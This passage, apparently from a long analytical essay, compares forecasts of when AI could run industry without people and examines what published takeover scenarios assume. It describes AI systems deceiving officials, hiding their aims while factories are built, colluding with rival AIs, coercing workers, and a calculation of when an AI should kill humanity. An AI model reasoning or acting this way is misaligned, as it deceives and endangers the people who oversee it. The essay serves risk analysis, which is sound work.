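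Only the first four rows are close to a forecast of industry that can reproduce itself, and they come from three people. The rest is indirect evidence, such as coding milestones, which bear on when AI might be able to design a factory, and production estimates, which bear on how many robots could work in it. Neither gives a date for a closed supply chain.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from differences between the events being forecast. The earliest median in the table is for software, where an AI system can test its work in seconds and copy itself at almost no cost. Forecasters of physical events have to allow for worn-out joints, construction and deliveries. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, made this point about *AI 2027*. He said that AI would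 need many more practical skills for the scenario to come true, and that people were starting to realise how much real-world inertia would delay change.

Forecasts also differ in their starting points and endpoints. AI Impacts uses the point when machines could do the work as its endpoint, while Cotra uses the point when AI systems are running enough of the supply chain to survive. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one estimate for AGI and separate gaps for superintelligence and for diffusion through the economy. Its test for superintelligence is whether an AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year if someone gave it control of labs and factories, so an AI could pass while people still ran every factory.

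The conditions attached to a forecast can move its median by many years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel considers about 80% likely. Without that condition, the median would fall at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625), which is later than 2050. Epoch AI's production range depends on an even stronger condition, a sudden leap in robot ability within about 20 months of publication.

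The forecasters also have different backgrounds. Cotra, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo study how AI could become dangerous, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose that work. Lee has spent years reporting on robots that arrived behind schedule. AI Impacts surveys published AI researchers, few of whom have run a mine or a chip plant. There appears to be no published survey of a large group of manufacturing engineers on when their own industries could run without people.

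Even a careful forecaster's date can shift. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast superintelligence for 2034, according to HotNews.ro, but by November he expected it in 2027. The April revision was based mostly on AI models' improved programming ability, not on robots.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that machines would soon do all human work have a long record of being wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had changed the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project.

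AI Impacts' 2016 survey is more informative because the researchers gave dates for specific mental and physical tasks. Their median forecast for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as quickly as a clothing-shop employee was about 2022. Robots can now fold laundry, but usually more slowly than people, and Erdil expects them to reach roughly human speed in 2027. The researchers expected robots to assemble any LEGO set by about 2024 or 2025, but nobody appears to have demonstrated that. They didn't expect AI to write a good high-school essay until about 2026, but language models could do so by 2023.

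This fits Moravec's observation in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults at reasoning than to make them match a small child at seeing and moving. That is a reason to trust the early dates for automating AI research more than the early dates for automating mines and factories.

Driverless cars arrived a few years later than predicted, and wide use is taking much longer. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eight years after his prediction. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

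Musk's forecasts for humanoid robots have also been too optimistic. In January 2025, he said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and that he was confident it would build several thousand. Tesla shipped between 150 and 500. Executives who sell robots have good reasons to announce ambitious targets, so the dates they give are weak evidence, even when the company eventually succeeds.

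Sceptics also make mistakes. Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He was right that many promised products would arrive late, but he also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose both their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo has offered something very close to that in San Francisco since 2024, although remote staff still help the cars in situations the software can't handle.

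In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. In January 2026 he added that robots in real use would still be far less dexterous than people beyond 2036. If he is right, Cotra's date would require robots to manage with simple grippers and special tools, as Binder thinks they could, or AI systems to find a route that doesn't depend on robot hands.

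Forecasts of established robots have been much more accurate. In 2017 the International Federation of Robotics expected factories to install over 1.7 million industrial robots between 2017 and 2020, and they installed about 1.6 million despite the pandemic. The federation was forecasting demand for a product that already worked, from customers who knew how to use it. Today's forecasts for humanoid robots lack that advantage, because nobody knows when the robots will be useful enough for most factories to want them.

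The laundry milestone looks likely to take about twice as long as the researchers expected, and public driverless taxis took 1.6 times as long as Brin expected. If Cotra's ten-year forecast is off by the same factors, self-sufficient AI would arrive between about 2042 and 2046, much closer to her date than to Lee's median. Two cases are weak evidence for such a correction, and both involve single products, whereas a whole supply chain might take longer. On the other hand, the engineers who worked on those products didn't have AI systems that could do much of the research.

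## What AI takeover scenarios assume about industry

None of these dates is a date for a takeover. AI systems could gain control of the world while they still needed people, or only long after they had stopped needing them, and what they would require from industry depends on the order. Published scenarios describe four possibilities:

- People build an automated economy, for profit or out of rivalry, and AI systems take control afterwards.
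- AI systems take control earlier and keep people at work.
- AI systems get rid of people before machines can run industry, then rebuild with whatever robots and chips are left.
- AI systems invent a technology that does the job of most of today's industry.

### People build it first

The most detailed example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues), which describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and China. In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain's superintelligent AI, Agent-5, convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about America to Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones for new factories and waive regulations there. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs work there for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs the workers through phones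 and augmented-reality glasses. The factories make some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly equipment for more factories.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
| Mid-2028 | The first special economic zones |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded, and new ones open around the world |
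| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 20 times as many as all the humanoids and robotic arms the world made in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's count. In notes to their other ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they count every new kind of robot, including many that don't move around. The zones have only about six months to reach a million a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that factories could switch to making robots about five times faster than factories switched to weapons in the Second World War, because a million superintelligences would manage the process.

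Tesla's Fremont plant provides a rough check on the story's deadline. The conversion took almost six months, and reaching full speed will take at least another year. At five times that pace, the whole process would take less than four months, so a car plant could meet the deadline. But the makers of gearboxes, sensors and bearings, and their own suppliers, would have to expand about as much in the same few months.

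The evidence for the fivefold figure is weak. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt". Even if the claim is true, it doesn't include the time needed to make the chips and generators, which other companies had already made.

Their doubling time has better support. They think the zones would double in about a year on their own, and faster while they could trade with the rest of the economy. One of their reference points is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. This comparison leaves out the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply the factory, which would also have to double, but Binder's calculation includes them and gives a similar answer.

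The zones also don't need closure at first, because they can trade. Early on, they take their ore from human mines and buy what they can't make. They need to supply everything themselves only once they outgrow the human economy or the people in it are gone.

The dates in the table show that people lose their last good chance to keep control about six months before the first zone opens, so the robots aren't what gives Agent-5 control. People lose that chance because officials have come to trust Agent-5's advice and don't want to give it up. Agent-5 could perhaps launch an open coup at that point, but people could probably still switch it off. The robots later remove that risk to Agent-5 and make people unnecessary. In the story's other ending, factories convert just as quickly, but a small committee of company leaders and officials stays in charge. Whether people keep control therefore depends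 on whose goals the AI systems serve, and rapid automation makes a mistake about those goals more harmful.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes a similar case without assuming superintelligence. It argues that people would do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it would be profitable. A company that had just trained an AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The AI systems would mostly behave well until they were strong enough to win. They could design and manage factories but would still need people or robots for the physical work, so this route also takes years of building.

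### A build-up in plain sight

One objection to any scenario with ordinary robots and factories is that people would see them and attack before the new industry was complete. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains that this is why some writers turn to nanotechnology. To replace human industry, a conventional robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, which would be hard to hide. The post guesses that an AI in control of one country could build such an industry in around a year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. That looks far too fast, since one fab now takes about three years to reach full production.

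The objection is strong against an AI that builds without permission. Cotra points out that an AI attempting a takeover now would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this.

Watching for an industrial build-up is a much less effective way to detect a takeover when people are doing the building. In *AI 2027*, governments and investors want as many factories as possible, so the AI hides only what it intends to do with them. An inspector would count the same number of robots in the special economic zones whether or not Agent-5 was loyal. Seeing the build-up would therefore help only if people had decided beforehand how much automation was too much, or had some other way to find out what the AI systems wanted.

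Cold Takes says that some warning signs are likely but probably would not be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. AI systems waiting for such a chance might cause only scattered incidents, which might not persuade the whole world to give up a profitable technology.

### Whether rivals could hold back

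Governments could, in principle, refuse to let the automated economy grow. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder argues that the temptation would never go away and that some country would eventually give in.

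Other writers also describe this competitive pressure. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview, Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence to gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. In *AI 2027*, China, which is behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the US president agrees. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States and China sabotage each other for about a year and then fight a war with drones and robots, which China wins because its industry grows faster. These stories illustrate the argument but can't be evidence for it, because the writers chose what the governments would do.

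Ordinary paperwork looks like one of the weaker ways for governments to slow construction. In Binder's model, the economy would still double in 17 months if every building came into use two years late. To prevent an industrial explosion, governments would have to refuse permits, not just delay them.

Control over key supplies would be more effective. At the start, an automated economy could be built in only some places, though Binder's claim that it could be built almost anywhere may be true once the right machines are plentiful. One Dutch company makes all the EUV machines, and two German sites make their optics, so a few governments could stop the supply of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. China already limits exports of the magnets used in motors, and the United States has banned some Chinese robots. But governments adopted these measures to gain an advantage over rivals, and the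 measures also give those rivals a reason to build their own supply. Older chips, which don't require EUV, would provide another way around a ban.

The newsletter Understanding AI noted that few robots, if any, can repair power lines or replace failing servers, and one of its readers wonders whether governments should consider banning robots that can. A ban would preserve people's leverage over AI systems. But a robot able to repair power lines could do a great deal of other useful work, so a ban would mean giving up more useful work every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal is easier to accept. They want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. The aim is to prevent any one group from gaining too much power, but it would also mean that no single government could complete the production loop alone.

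Speed is also a problem for governments. A government can act quickly against one product from one company. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. Keeping up with a whole economy would be harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

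How hard it is for a country to hold back also depends on how far behind a delay would leave it. Binder's estimate that a two-year head start means four times the production applies only once a whole economy doubles every year. His simple formula for the first years of the transition gives a smaller gap. With heavy investment, a country four years into the build-up would produce about one and a half times as much as an equal country that had started two years later. The country that started first would have more than four times as much automated industry, which would matter in a war, but the other would still have most of its old economy to rely on.

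Rivals have sometimes restrained themselves for decades. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. As Kokotajlo and colleagues note, major data centres are hard to miss, and past nuclear treaties could be a starting point for an agreement on AI. But a robot factory, unlike a bomb, might earn a fortune, so Binder is probably right that a worldwide ban would eventually break down. A delay of several years looks much more achievable, because so few places can make the hardest parts. Binder considers a few years negligible when the arrival date of AGI is so uncertain, but they could be very valuable to people trying to find out whether their AI systems are trustworthy.

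### Taking control while people still work

An AI system that needs human workers can't kill them all, but, as Cotra points out, it might still be able to rule them.

AI Impacts considers it possible but difficult for an AI to enslave or persuade the workers it needs. The people with the necessary skills live all over the world and disagree about politics, so controlling all of them would be much harder than controlling a small, chosen group. This is a good point if each of them has to agree to serve an AI, but most would only have to keep going to work. A technician in a power station follows instructions from a manager, who follows instructions from a company, and neither needs to know who makes the decisions at the top. In the last years of *AI 2027*, leaders and managers still go through the motions of leading and managing.

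Workers could use their leverage only if they knew that something was wrong, agreed on what to do about it and could endure the consequences. They would depend on the electricity grid too, so shutting it down to stop an AI would also cut off their own water, heating and hospitals. The AI systems might have backup power for days, while a city without electricity would be in trouble within hours.

Rulers have often depended on the people they ruled. Judging by that history, dependence protects people from extermination much better than it protects them from losing control. In the early 20th century, around a thousand senior officials, most of them British, administered about 300 million people in India. They relied on Indians for nearly all the labour and most of the soldiers. Mass refusal to cooperate helped end British rule, but only after decades of organising. Binder makes the related point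 that modern states have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. That need made governments more accountable but did not prevent dictatorships.

A workforce of a few thousand would be the easiest to coerce, but an argument Lee makes in his debate with Cotra suggests that by the time so few people were enough, AI systems would hardly need any. If the systems needed only a thousand human bodies, they could use humanoid robots instead, even if the robots broke down every week and had to be repaired or replaced.

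This period could still be long. A reader commenting in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a discussion of the AI Impacts argument, predicts that an AI bent on expansion would find that keeping some people around, possibly for several human generations, would take the fewest resources and the least time. A takeover of this kind needs AI systems that people trust with important decisions or can't easily remove from them, but it needs almost nothing new from industry.

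### Getting rid of people too early

AI Impacts argues that if an AI still depended on people, killing everyone would also destroy the AI.

The choice between acting early and waiting can be written as a comparison between two risks. Let *p* be the chance that an AI system could rebuild industry without people if it acted now, and *q* the chance that people would stop it if it waited until it was self-sufficient. If survival is all that matters to it and waiting would otherwise succeed, it does better to act early only if

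*p* > 1 − *q*

If waiting carried a 10% risk, the AI would need to be more than 90% sure that it could rebuild. Nothing about today's supply chains could justify that confidence. But if the AI expected people to replace it within a month, the risk from waiting (*q*) would be close to 1, and even a poor chance of rebuilding might look worthwhile. The argument is therefore stronger for a patient AI that feels safe than for one with little to lose.

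It also gives no protection from an AI that doesn't plan ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar. One commenter in the same discussion compares the danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. A fairly weak system might act out the role of an evil AI, do enormous damage and only later discover that nobody is left to maintain it.

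There are three main replies on behalf of a more capable AI. One is that the argument holds only until automation is complete, because dependence then ends. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI testing the skills it would need, and adds that asking an AI to prove it can recreate itself would obviously be dangerous. But the owner of each fab, mine and power station has a reason to ask an AI to run that one site, and together these ordinary commercial projects could provide most of the proof without anyone asking for it all at once.

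The second reply is that an AI could keep a small group of workers alive. The group would have to be small enough to control and large enough to look after all the sites, and Lee's argument about mines and cables suggests that it may be a long time before any group could be both.

The third reply is that stockpiles would give an AI time. Readers of the AI Impacts post suggest that an AI could have years to learn how to repair and expand existing automated industry, or that it might find a much simpler way to make computers.

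Cotra's scenario for 2026 has 10,000 general-purpose robots, or about two for each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. If their number doubled every year, it would take more than 12 years to reach the 60 million that might replace everyone who sustains today's AI. By then, about 30% of the original chips would still work at the failure rate Meta found, and less than 5% at IBM's rates if nobody repaired them. A much smaller AI population could manage with fewer robots and chips. But doubling every year would require an industry that can already make robots, and the 10,000 robots would first have to restart one.

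After a takeover, AIs could get metal, motors and vehicles from the world's scrap and unused machinery for decades, and could reuse millions of industrial arms. If a robot needed only as much computing as the low end of Carlsmith's range, existing AI chips could control an enormous workforce. But salvaged bearings, sensors and chips are like the imported parts in the lunar factory, except that no new shipments arrive, so they could support only a limited number of robots.

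This scenario needs very capable robots to be in place already, with electricity from the first day, and they would have to learn the hardest trades before their supplies ran out. That looks extremely unlikely with the robots of 2026. It would become easier as companies deployed more robots, but an AI that had to wait for that would be relying on people to build it an automated economy.

### Technology that replaces factories

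In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The book's middle section tells a story about how people might lose control. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story only as an example, since nobody can know the details in advance.

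Nanotechnology is especially important to this argument because it would remove the practical problems of the other routes. Self-replicating microscopic machines could work without human labour or a vulnerable electricity grid, and nobody would see a factory being built. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* supposes that a superintelligence could develop them within weeks.

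This scenario replaces nearly all the assumptions about industry with one about research, that an AI could go from a design to a working machine very quickly. The first experiments would need laboratories staffed by people or robots. An AI that relied on human researchers would still need their cooperation, or would have to mislead them about what they were making.

The same post attributes much of the scepticism about AI risk to many people finding superintelligence and nanotechnology each unlikely, and the combination even more so. But the two aren't independent. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. If superintelligence raised the chance of nanotechnology to 60%, the chance of both would be 12%.

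Some readers think it's a mistake to focus on nanotechnology at all. In the discussion of the AI Impacts post, one argues that something smarter than people could win with a plan nobody predicted, so refuting individual examples doesn't make anyone safe. This is a sensible warning for people who design safeguards, but it is less useful for judging how soon a takeover could happen, because an unnamed technology could take a week or 50 years to develop.

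The book's conclusion doesn't depend on a fast route, though. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly want something that led it to do so, and no existing plan would prevent this. An AI that spent 20 years running an economy full of robots could satisfy the first premise as well as one with molecular machines. A slower route would matter more for the third premise, because people would have longer to find a plan that worked. Lawfare considers the thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

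### Which assumptions are necessary

The table shows which assumptions each scenario can't do without and which only make it faster.

| Assumption | People build it first | People kept at work | People gone first | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that can do nearly any physical job | Necessary | Only faster | Necessary from the first day | Only faster |
| Many millions of robots | Necessary | Only faster | Only faster, if thousands are enough to start | Not needed |
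| Closure | Necessary before people can go | Not needed | Necessary before stocks run out | Necessary for the new technology |
| New chips | Necessary | Necessary, but people can make them | Necessary before the old ones fail | Necessary until something replaces them |
| Output that doubles in about a year | Only faster | Only faster | Close to necessary, because stocks run down | Only faster |
| Secrecy or permission | Necessary: permission to build and secrecy about aims | Necessary: secrecy about aims, or the power to coerce | Necessary: secrecy until people are gone | Necessary: secrecy or permission for the research |
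| Alignment failure in many AI systems | Necessary, unless one system dominates | Necessary, unless one system dominates | Only faster, if one system can do it alone | Only faster, if one system can do it alone |

The last row matters most for the two slower scenarios, since many companies and countries would have powerful AI systems by the time industry could run without people. Some readers of Cold Takes hope these systems would keep each other in check. Cold Takes replies that a balance of power wouldn't help if the systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together against them.

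The chance that all the leading AI systems have goals that conflict with people's depends on why alignment fails. Suppose five leading systems each have a 20% chance of having such goals. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five have them is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If the failures come from a flaw in a training method that all five companies use, the chance could be close to 20%. Companies do use similar methods, so the true figure is probably much nearer 20% than independent failures would suggest.

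Shared hostility to people isn't enough either, because AI systems with different goals would also be rivals. *AI 2027* addresses this by having the American and Chinese systems design a joint successor that serves both, with each side checking that the other installs it. Nobody knows whether AI systems could make such a deal. In the story, only the Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it keeps quiet because it wants a share. A similarly capable AI that was loyal to people could have told them what Agent-5 was doing in early 2028, when the factories were planned but not yet built.
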